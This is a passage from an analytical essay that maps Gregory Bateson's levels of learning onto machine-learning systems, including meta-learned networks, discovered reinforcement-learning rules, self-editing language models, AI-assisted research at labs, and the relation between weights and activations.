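Miconi then switched off Π × P, so that a network could learn only through its activations. The network failed on the training tasks and on an easier withheld task, even with twice as many units. When Miconi let only ten units change the connections among themselves, the networks still learned, though less smoothly, so the extra storage that changeable connections provide is not the whole explanation. Miconi also replaced evolution, the top loop, with a single very long life of 1,000 tasks in a row. The network performed at chance on the matching task, so more experience at the lower levels did not make up for the missing loop.

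Programmers can nest as many loops as they like, so counting loops in the code would mean little. Miconi therefore proposes two conditions. A loop counts as a learning loop if, within each pass, the learner acquires new and unpredictable information, stores it, and uses it before the pass ends. One loop is the "meta" of another if what the learner gains in the first should improve learning in the second. In a bandit task, a programmer might write each pull of an arm as a loop of reaching, grasping and pulling. But the payoff from one pull can help only with later pulls, so each pull is just a long time step, and the whole series of pulls is the learning loop.

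These conditions give Bateson's scheme a principled way to divide a machine's history into episodes, a task he had left to the organism. They are narrower than his definitions in one respect, since a higher loop expected to make learning worse would not count as "meta", whereas Learning II can hinder later learning.

If a single trial is Learning I, then the task loop is Learning II and the evolutionary loop is formally Learning III. But the network arguably does very little in a trial, since each pair of signals always has the same right answer within a task. One could therefore call the fully trained response zero learning, and every loop above it would drop a level. Miconi argues that the matching task is equivalent to a simplified version of Harlow's experiment. The first signal represents which of two objects the experimenter lifts, and the second represents whether there was food under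 it. The monkey should then choose object 1 if the signals match and object 0 otherwise. Miconi concedes, however, that such simple trials are arguably closer to "learning to memorize" than to learning to learn.

The learner at the top level is a lineage of networks, because each network keeps the same W and Π all its life. Bateson thought that psychologists should ask up to what level an animal learns and from what level its genes take over, and that evolution had slowly pushed this boundary upwards. In Miconi's system, the boundary lies between the task loop and the evolutionary loop. Miconi also describes a fourth loop, not yet built, in which one network would meet many tasks in its lifetime and carry over what it learned. A network that got quicker at learning new kinds of task during its own life would be much closer to what Bateson had in mind.

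### Update rules that a program discovers

Miconi wrote the update rule and let evolution adjust the network that used it. In a *Nature* paper from Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) instead had a program discover the update rule. In reinforcement learning, researchers normally write the loss formula for the learner, or agent, by hand. In their method, a second neural network, the meta-network, computes the loss from the agent's predictions and rewards.

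The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first update rule is random too. Many agents then learn in parallel, each in its own environment and all with the same meta-network. The program estimates how well they do, calculates what small change to the meta-network would have made them do better, and makes that change. The agents also make some predictions with no preassigned meaning, so that the meta-network can learn to use them. In the finished rule, some of these predictions captured upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's later choices would be.

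Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and then tried it unchanged on two unfamiliar collections of environments. They discovered a second rule, Disco103, on all of these environments and tested both rules on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rules beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with far more weights than those used in discovery, and improved as the researchers added environments.

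*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* presented a method that finds both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had several such methods but had rarely compared them.

Despite its scale, this is Learning II. An agent that masters one game corrects its choices within a fixed set, which is Learning I, and the meta-network changes how the agent makes those corrections. It would be Learning III only if the agents were themselves learning how to learn, as the bandit networks were. The evidence for Learning II is unusually good because the rule helps agents in games that weren't used to discover it, so the gain can't come from stored answers.

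It also comes close to what von Goldammer and Paul thought impossible, because the program changes the instructions for learning as well as the data. The calculation that adjusts the meta-network never changes, but any such system will have some fixed rule at the top. Bateson similarly held that genes set an upper limit for every organism, and he did not deny that an animal could reach the levels below that limit.

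### Models that write their own training data

The rule that Oh and colleagues discovered belongs to a whole population of agents. In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, a single model learns to produce material for its own training. The method, SEAL, works as follows when the aim is to store the contents of a passage in the weights:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from it.
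2. A copy of the model fine-tunes on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this with several self-edits, picks the one that led to the best answers, and trains the original model to write more like that.

Steps 2 and 3 are Learning I, because the copy learns what the passage contains. Step 4 is Learning II, because it changes how well the model learns from passages. Zweiger and colleagues tested this with a model with about 7 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after fine-tuning on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together.

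| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own list, before step 4 | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's own list, after step 4 | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Fine-tuning on the bare passage achieved almost nothing, so the form of the training text matters a great deal. Learning II accounts for the difference between the third row and the last. After two rounds, the results were already better than those from the lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, and later rounds added less and less. Zweiger and colleagues think that the model soon settled on breaking passages into small facts that are easy to learn. In Bateson's terms, it acquired one good habit, and nothing suggests that it got faster at acquiring them.

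In a second experiment, the self-edit consisted of settings for the training procedure. A smaller model, with about 1 billion weights, had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. It could pick the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and which rotated or reflected copies of the examples to add. The researchers trained it on 11 puzzles and tested it on 8 others, with five attempts at each. The success rate was 20 per cent (8 of 40 attempts) before the outer loop and 72.5 per cent (29 of 40) afterwards.

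The model seems to be doing the engineer's job of setting the learning rate. But the researchers chose puzzles that the small model could solve with good settings, and earlier work had used one setting for every puzzle, so the model may just have learned that setting. Testing whether it can judge what a puzzle needs would require puzzles that call for different settings.

In both SEAL and *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model produces only training data and settings, and people chose the update method that uses them. The 2026 paper defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself to do better at a task later, which could in principle include arbitrary code. In its outline of SEAL, even the template for writing self-edits stays the same in every round. A system that revised the template based on how well the outer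 loop then worked would add a third level.

Self-modification is another possible route to Learning III. Miconi cites Schmidhuber's 1993 suggestion that a network able to output its own weight changes could also change how it changes itself, and so on without limit. SEAL partly meets this requirement, because the model uses the same weights to store facts and to write its self-edits. But the outer loop discards each fine-tuned copy, so the changes don't build up. When Zweiger and colleagues kept the changes and applied them one after another, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. Testing for Learning III would require a different measurement, such as whether the self-edits a model writes after fifty updates teach it more than its first ones did, and whether that improvement itself speeds up.

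### AI systems that work on AI research

In at least one research laboratory, language models now help design the training of other models. OpenAI gives its own view of this in *Research acceleration*, a post of 6 September 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes OpenAI's definition of the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

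OpenAI measured all of this itself. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set and defined the target and decided that it had met it, and that its evidence is mostly about spending. One of its figures expresses the agents' work in workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

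A task is "well-defined" when someone has already settled what would count as an answer. On such a task, in Bateson's terms, the agent corrects its choices within a set of alternatives, while people choose and revise the set. The division of work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems similar. In June 2026, the company described a future in which efficiency keeps rising but people still decide the direction of research, and according to The Decoder, it sees itself on that path. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck there.

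Anthropic relates this bottleneck to Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a job limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose agents do 80 per cent of the research work ten times as fast and people do the remaining 20 per cent at the old speed. The whole job takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times as fast.

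The test for Learning III is whether each improved model makes the next improvement easier to find. Suppose the first new model takes 12 months and each model's help cuts the time for the next by 30 per cent. The intervals would be 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, falling like the count in a successful reversal test. But later improvements are probably harder to find. If each took 1.4 times as much work as the one before, the intervals would be 12, 11.8, 11.5 and 11.3 months, and the laboratory would hardly notice the loop even though the agents were helping just as much.

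Even a clear fall in the intervals would be hard to interpret, because laboratories spend more on computers and staff every year, which can shorten them without any learning. Totals of work done by agents can't separate these causes. A better measure would be how much computing and people's time each improvement to training takes, with the difficulty of the problems held as constant as possible.

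Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post on the dangers of this loop at about the same time. In it, he asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.

The agent that runs the experiments is usually a frozen model, so its own weights don't change when it finds a better way to train its successor. Any Learning III here is in the formal sense and belongs to the laboratory, its staff and its series of models.

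### Freedom from old habits

None of these systems shows Learning III in Bateson's fuller sense. Miconi's networks and the agents trained by Oh and colleagues have expectations about tasks, but the experiments never make those expectations conflict so strongly that one must be abandoned. The model fine-tuned on reliable and unreliable tags did face such a conflict when its training answers contradicted definitions carrying the tag it had learned to rely on, but it mostly kept relying on that tag. Bateson expected the products of Learning II to persist in this way, and the result shows no sign of movement to a higher level.

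A language model can easily write that its training has shaped its habits without its noticing. This sounds like the fourth item on Bateson's list, but it may be no more than Learning I, because the model could have picked up such sentences from its training text. It would be more interesting if this knowledge changed what the model learned next. One could tell a model truthfully that its earlier data had favoured a certain bias, fine-tune it on new data with the same bias, and see whether it acquired less of the bias than a model given an irrelevant message of the same length. The effect would also have to appear with biases the researchers had never used before, because otherwise the message might be working like an inoculation prompt, as a context marker for one trait.

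SEAL comes closest to the fifth item, in which the learner limits or directs its own Learning II, because the model helps decide its next training. But this training mostly teaches it facts or single puzzles, and the model's reward comes only from the resulting score. To match Bateson's description, the model would have to choose training that changed how it learns, and be able to refuse some of that training.

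Bateson described the freedom of people who already had a character and came to hold it less tightly, often with some harm to themselves. A language model that can play a pirate and then a tax adviser within a minute has not necessarily gained that freedom. If the persona selection model is right, the language model acquired its range of characters in pretraining, before it had any settled character.

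## Whether weights and activations follow the levels

The cases in the earlier sections don't fit a neat scheme in which Learning I happens in a language model's activations, Learning II in its weights and Learning III in its training procedure. An engineer therefore can't reliably tell the level of a change by finding out which of these it altered.

### The cases side by side

The table has a row for each level except zero learning, where nothing changes, and a column for each place where a change can be stored. "External text" means the notes and saved attempts that a harness keeps outside the model. The table lists adaptation to a prompt under Learning I. Nearly all the placements are inferences from Bateson's definitions.

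| Level | Weights | Activations | External text | Training procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning I | A network trained on one task | The labels "vo" and "mip", learned from a prompt | A note that electronics prices are in cents | Empty |
| Learning II | The bandit networks' outer loop; fine-tuning on reliable and unreliable tags | GPT-3 over a series of casinos | Saved attempts that led an agent to stop testing its queries | A learning rate that rises after each reversal; the discovered rule Disco57 |
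| Learning III, formal sense | Miconi's evolving networks | Empty | Empty | Only on paper: a rule that speeds up the outer loop |
| Learning III, Bateson's fuller sense | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

Learning II has an entry in every column, so knowing whether a change is in the weights or the activations is not enough to determine its level. The evidence is stronger for some entries than for others. Researchers measured later learning directly for the bandit networks and the tags. The evidence that GPT-3 improved across the casinos is weaker, because several other models showed no such effect on similar tests, and the evidence that the agent habitually skips tests comes from one database.

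The empty cell in the top row follows from the definitions. The training procedure determines how weights change, so for the network any change to the procedure is a change in a process of learning. If we treat the engineer as the learner, the cell is no longer empty, because choosing the best of three learning rates is Learning I.

The same reason does not explain why the cell for activations at Learning III is empty. Filling it would require a frozen model that gets faster at learning new families of tasks within one prompt. A prompt with five families, five tasks per family and ten examples per task would contain 250 examples, or 5,000 tokens at 20 tokens per example. That was too long for GPT-3, but researchers now give models 64,000-token documents.

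The columns also overlap. Disco57 is part of the training procedure for the agents trained with it, but it consists of the weights of a second network, so which column it belongs in depends on which network we treat as the learner.

### Two ways to number the levels

The numbers in the table depend on what we count as Learning I. In a prompt-based numbering, adaptation to a prompt is Learning I, pretraining is Learning II, and changes to the training procedure are Learning III. In a weight-based numbering, which von Goldammer and Paul use, a frozen model shows only zero learning, weight updates are Learning I, and changes to the training procedure are Learning II.

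The change of numbering does not move every process by one step, however. It moves only those that involve learning from a prompt.

| Process | Prompt-based numbering | Weight-based numbering |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen model uses the examples in its prompt | Learning I | Zero learning |
| Pretraining stores a fact | Learning I | Learning I |
| Pretraining improves the use of examples | Learning II | Learning I |
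| A new procedure stores facts in fewer steps | Learning II | Learning II |
| A new procedure teaches the use of examples in fewer steps | Learning III | Learning II |

The weight-based numbering gives each level its own place only by treating all weight updates alike. It assigns zero learning to activations, Learning I to weights and Learning II to the procedure. In the experiments with handwritten characters, one mixture of data made a network store labels, and another made it find labels in its prompt. Only the second mixture gave the network a new way to learn, but the weight-based numbering puts both on the same level.

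The weight-based numbering also fails because changes to the weights alone can produce Learning II, even if we start counting at the weights. The network with two gates relearned its two tasks faster and faster while its update rule stayed the same. The model that trained on reliable and unreliable tags later learned more from definitions with one tag than with the other, also under a fixed rule. In both cases only the weights changed, and this changed the course of later weight updates.

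The prompt-based numbering has its own problem, because it quickly reaches levels that Bateson thought nearly unattainable. A laboratory that got better at finding new procedures for teaching the use of examples would be at Learning IV. The number rises by one with every loop that someone adds, which is not the kind of achievement Bateson meant.

### A prompt as a small change of weights

Both numberings depend on being able to tell a change of weights from a change of activations. Dherin and colleagues prove that the two can have the same effect on a transformer's output. Their proof uses an attention layer, which gathers information from earlier text, and a second layer, which multiplies the result by a table of weights W.

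Let a be the list of numbers that the attention layer produces for a word on its own, and let a′ be the list it produces when earlier text comes before the word. With the earlier text, the second layer computes W × a′. Dherin and colleagues look for a change M to the weights that would give the same result without the earlier text:

(W + M) × a = W × a′

Subtracting W × a from both sides leaves

M × a = W × (a′ − a)

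Many tables M satisfy this. The one with the smallest entries, measured by the sum of their squares, is

M = W × (a′ − a) × aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is the list a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying M by a gives aᵀ × a, which equals |a|² and cancels, so the equation holds. However long the prompt is, every row of M is a multiple of a, which makes M about as simple as a table can be. M leaves the result unchanged for any input at right angles to a.

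To see how the change works, suppose W is the single row (2, 1) and the prompt affects two words, A and B, as follows.

| Word | a, without earlier text | a′, with earlier text | W × a′ | M | (W + M) × a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | (1, 1) | 5 |
| B | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 |

The weights that reproduce the prompt's effect on word A are (3, 2). Applied to word B, they give 1 instead of the required 2, and the original weights also give 1 without any earlier text. Each word therefore needs its own change of weights. Ordinary training makes one change that applies to every later input, and Dherin and colleagues suggest that in general no single change can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect.

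The assumptions are mild. The vector a must not be all zeros, and the part of the network that gathers earlier text must feed into a layer of weights. The short proof leaves out skip connections. A longer version covers them and stacks of layers, with an extra change to each layer's bias.

The theorem proves little about learning because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network reading nonsense. The computer never calculates M, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit. They also write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of additions can take this form. The size of each step is more interesting because it reflects how much one more token alters the attention layer's output.

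In a transformer with a simplified kind of attention and hand-picked weights, a prompt of paired inputs and outputs has exactly the effect of one gradient step on the squared errors of those examples. So a transformer can learn from a prompt by something equivalent to gradient descent, though that doesn't show that real language models do.

The experiments used small transformers trained to fit linear functions, not text. In a ten-layer network, the ordinary computation and the one with changed weights agreed to about a millionth. Fine-tuning the same kind of network on the examples reduced the error in a similar way to the implicit changes and moved the weights in similar directions. In a one-layer network, the researchers fitted a single fixed change to as many as 100 queries. The change approximated the prompt's effect on new queries better when it was fitted to more queries.

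One argument for placing a frozen model at zero learning was that its weights stay the same. The theorem weakens this argument, because a different computation with changed weights and no prompt would give the same answers, and we would probably call that change Learning I. But the theorem doesn't show that the frozen model belongs at Learning I, since it applies equally to a network that corrects no errors. We still have to look at the model's behaviour to tell whether the examples correct its errors.

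### Temporary states made of weights

In some networks, the temporary state is a set of weights in the plainest sense. A recurrent network carries its memory forward as a list of numbers of fixed length, which limits how much of a long text it can keep. Training, on the other hand, manages to pack an enormous collection of text into a model's weights. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, therefore build a layer whose memory is itself a small model. As each token arrives, the layer takes a training step:

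new memory weights = old memory weights − r × (slope of the layer's own loss on this token)

The layer's loss is self-supervised, which means it comes from the text and needs no outside labels. The steps continue while the finished network is in use, so the method is called test-time training. Sun and colleagues tried a linear model and a two-layer network as the memory.

*One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) applies the idea to video. It calls training the whole network the outer loop and training inside the layer the inner loop. The layer trains a new series of weights for each input sequence.

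These memory weights fit both definitions. They multiply inputs and change by gradient descent, like other weights, but they last no longer than activations. Only the weights from the outer loop are frozen.

Bateson's definitions don't depend on the answer. The inner loop adapts to one text and the outer loop improves that adaptation, so the two loops are related as they are in the bandit networks and MAML. A recurrent network with a plain list of numbers as its memory would have an inner loop at the same level. One complication is that the layer corrects errors on its own loss, not errors in the network's final answers, so the outer loop has to ensure that reducing the layer's loss also reduces the errors in those answers.

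### Ordering the parts by how often they change

If weights and activations differ only in degree, one could rank the parts of a network by how often they change, as Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) do in *Nested Learning*. They define a part's frequency as the number of updates it receives in the time it takes to process one data point. When two parts have the same frequency, the one whose result the other needs counts as faster. On this scale, the usual transformer has only the two extremes. Its attention layers have infinite frequency, and the feed-forward layers that hold much of its long-term knowledge have a frequency of zero once training ends.

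The ranking makes sense because the two kinds of part can follow the same rule. In the simplified form called linear attention, the network keeps a temporary table and adds to it for every token:

new table = old table + v × kᵀ

k is a list of numbers that later tokens can use to find this one, and v is the information this token supplies to them. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 gives the same formula, if the loss decreases as the table gets better at turning k into v. An attention table can therefore be seen as something the prompt trains. Behrouz and colleagues also make the reverse comparison, describing pretraining as in-context learning with the entire training set as its input.

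Momentum, a standard refinement of gradient descent, shows why the levels of Behrouz and colleagues are not Bateson's. With momentum, the program keeps a running total of recent gradients and moves each weight by that total. They count this as two levels, since one process stores gradients and another uses them. Suppose the single weight with a flipping target uses momentum, in the common version where old gradients fade from the total, and settles completely before each flip. The total has then faded to nothing by the time the target flips, so every reversal is the mirror image of the one before and takes the same number of steps, which means that the extra level adds no Learning II by the reversal test.

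Frequency also doesn't separate cases that Bateson's scheme distinguishes. In the casinos, GPT-3 learned which machine paid better and roughly how large payoffs were. It learned both at the same rate, from the same tokens, in its activations. During pretraining, the same updates to the same weights can store a name and improve the model's ability to copy names.

The frequencies do explain why more than two kinds of memory might be useful. Behrouz and colleagues propose a range, from fast parts that adapt and forget quickly to slow parts that keep what lasts. They argue that such a system can partly recover what its fast parts have forgotten. Their model, HOPE, follows this design and includes a component that learns its own update rule. They call its results promising on tasks such as learning a new language. A component that improves its own update rule would be a candidate for Learning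 II, whichever column it belonged in, but the test would be whether later tasks take fewer examples.

### The same facts by two routes

The choice between weights and activations has practical consequences, even if the line between them is blurred. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its prompt. They then asked it questions that required it to use the information in a new way.

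One test for the reversal curse used training text that gave the names of invented celebrities followed by their descriptions, then gave the model a description and asked for the name. With the whole training set in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time. When fine-tuned on that set instead, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing.

The score was low because the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen as answers in training, whatever the description. These names belonged to other celebrities in the training set, whose descriptions came before their names. In Bateson's terms, the model was choosing from the wrong set of alternatives, since training had taught it which names may follow a description and the right one was not among them.

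The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. Lampinen and colleagues also used statements about nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and simple syllogisms. The model did better on both when the facts were in its prompt, especially on the syllogisms, though fine-tuning still beat chance there. Their largest test replaced the words in a realistic hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Prompting was only moderately better on this test, and fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported them. Neither method helped much with categories about which the model had learned only a single fact.

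The researchers then had a model read the training text in its prompt and write out what followed from it, and they added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as putting the text in the prompt on the celebrities, and often better on the hierarchy. The weights could store the reversed facts once the training text stated them. SEAL, whose model learns to write lists of implications for its own training, relies on the same effect.

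This makes it unlikely that the two routes differ in level. Both teach the model facts about invented things, which is Learning I however widely the facts generalise. A better explanation may be that pretraining has improved in-context learning much more than fine-tuning. Ordinary pretraining rewards the model for using the text in its prompt flexibly, but it doesn't directly reward weights that are easy to fine-tune on new facts. If so, the gap is a result of earlier Learning II rather than a permanent difference between weights and activations. Training with an outer loop like MAML's on facts and their reversals would test this.

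Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini 1.5 Flash in their main experiments, and newer models may behave differently. They think the pattern probably extends to other models because separate studies had found each half of it in several models. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents partly repeated one another and longer prompts made the model confuse things. In those tests, fine-tuning and in-context learning did not use exactly the same text.

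### The best case for the split

There are still good reasons why weights so often hold Learning II and activations Learning I. They concern speed, persistence and control.

A learner can learn about a series of tasks only by going through several of them, so Learning II has to be slower than the Learning I it draws on. Activations change with every token, weights change over many texts, and a laboratory may revise its training procedure once per model. In the bandit experiments, too, the weights changed far more slowly than the expectations held in the activations.

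A learner also has to keep what it finds out about a series of tasks from one task to the next. Behrouz and colleagues compare a language model after pretraining to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Such a model starts every conversation with the same habits of learning, however many conversations it has had. In the bandit experiments, the engineers cleared the activations after every task, so only the weights could carry information to the next one.

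The argument from control is the strongest, because Bateson defined each level as a change in the process below it. The weights determine how a network computes its activations, and activations in a frozen model cannot alter the weights. Likewise, the training procedure determines how the weights change, and the weights don't normally alter the procedure. This order of control looks very much like Bateson's arrangement.

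In all the cases, a change at one level must outlast the episodes of the level below. This is a weaker rule than the split between weights and activations suggests. GPT-3's activations satisfied it because five casinos fitted into one prompt and the activations carried over from one to the next. Changes to weights satisfy it easily, but weights also store many facts, so persistence alone doesn't show that a change is Learning II.

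How quickly a system learns depends more on its design than on whether it stores what it learns in weights or activations. The memory weights in test-time training change with every token. A few dozen examples were enough to realign a misaligned model by changing its weights, while a prompt can hold thousands of examples.

Control runs one way, from weights to activations, only while the model is frozen. During fine-tuning, adding an instruction such as "You are Bob." changed what the weights learned from the examples that followed it. In SEAL, the model writes text that it is then trained on. In both cases the prompt shapes the weights, which would be unexpected if weights were always the higher level.

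The two classifications are useful for different purposes. To undo a change, one needs to know where it is stored, because clearing a prompt doesn't alter the weights, and deleting a note doesn't alter the weights or the other notes. Finding out how the change affects later learning requires measuring that learning.

### Doubts about a single ladder

If a prompt changes what the weights learn, that is hard to fit on a ladder where every store governs the one below. Bateson admitted a similar problem with his own scheme. In a closing note to his essay, he writes that he had assumed a ladder without branches and thought it wise to start there, but that the real world of learning would not fit on it.

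His reason comes from logic. Suppose that C1 is a set of statements, C2 a set of statements about those in C1, and C3 a set of statements about those in C2. A statement that C1 is related to C2 as C2 is to C3 is about all three sets, so it belongs to none of them. Bateson had made such statements throughout the essay, for example when he used reversals in Learning I to infer what to expect of Learning III, so the essay did not fit on the ladder it described.

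Bateson concluded that researchers should look for learning that lies outside the levels and concerns how they relate to each other. He thought art often involved this kind of learning, because it connects habits people can't put into words with what they are currently conscious of.

A plainer example could be an agent working on a database when a query that used to work fails. The agent may have made a slip in this query, one of its notes may be out of date, or its whole way of exploring databases may be wrong. Correcting the slip is Learning I, and correcting the way of exploring is Learning II. If the agent got better at telling which correction a failure needs, it would be learning how errors at one level relate to errors at another, a kind of learning that has no numbered level in Bateson's scheme. An experimenter could test for it by mixing the kinds of failure and counting how often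 the agent repairs the wrong thing.

Bateson also thought that higher and lower levels explain each other, though he left open whether levels that aren't neighbours affect each other directly. The fine-tuning experiments may show a lower level explaining a higher one. Through ordinary Learning I about which answers were right, the model learned which tag to rely on, and that reliance then shaped what it learned next.

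Von Goldammer and Paul take the objection much further. They point out that Bateson's levels describe the results of learning, and argue that building a learner requires the process that leads from one level to the next. Classical logic, they say, has no operation for crossing between levels. They add that a learner at Learning II must distinguish itself from its picture of the situation. To do that it must refer to itself, which leads to contradiction in classical logic.

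Their alternative relies on heterarchy, an idea from a 1945 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, whom Bateson knew well. A heterarchy is an arrangement without a top, as when someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. They hold that thinking combines hierarchies with heterarchies, so no one can set it out as a sequence of steps. Modelling it would require the many-valued logic of the philosopher Gotthard Günther, in which a statement is judged from several standpoints at once. They therefore deny that machines built on classical logic are capable of Learning II.

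Bateson replies to this in the same essay. He notes that the "if" and "then" of logic involve no time, whereas causes and effects in a computer do. A computer given a paradox alternates between the two answers instead of running into a contradiction. Training a network is circular in the same harmless way. The weights produce an answer, the error in the answer changes the weights, and the changed weights produce the next answer.

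Von Goldammer and Paul also hold that we can observe or measure only the products of such processes. But they rely on the reversal test, which counts products, when they say that nobody has seen a network's relearning get shorter. If that count can show that networks lack Learning II, it should also be able to show that some have it, as the network with two gates seems to.

They are more convincing when they say that the levels interweave. An AI agent that helps to improve a training procedure got its abilities from an earlier version of that procedure. The procedure is above the weights when it produces the agent, and below them when the agent revises it. We can remove this circularity by dating each model and each version of the procedure, so that every change acts on something later. The changes then have an order in time but no highest level, and the level number we give to any change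 depends on which model we start from.
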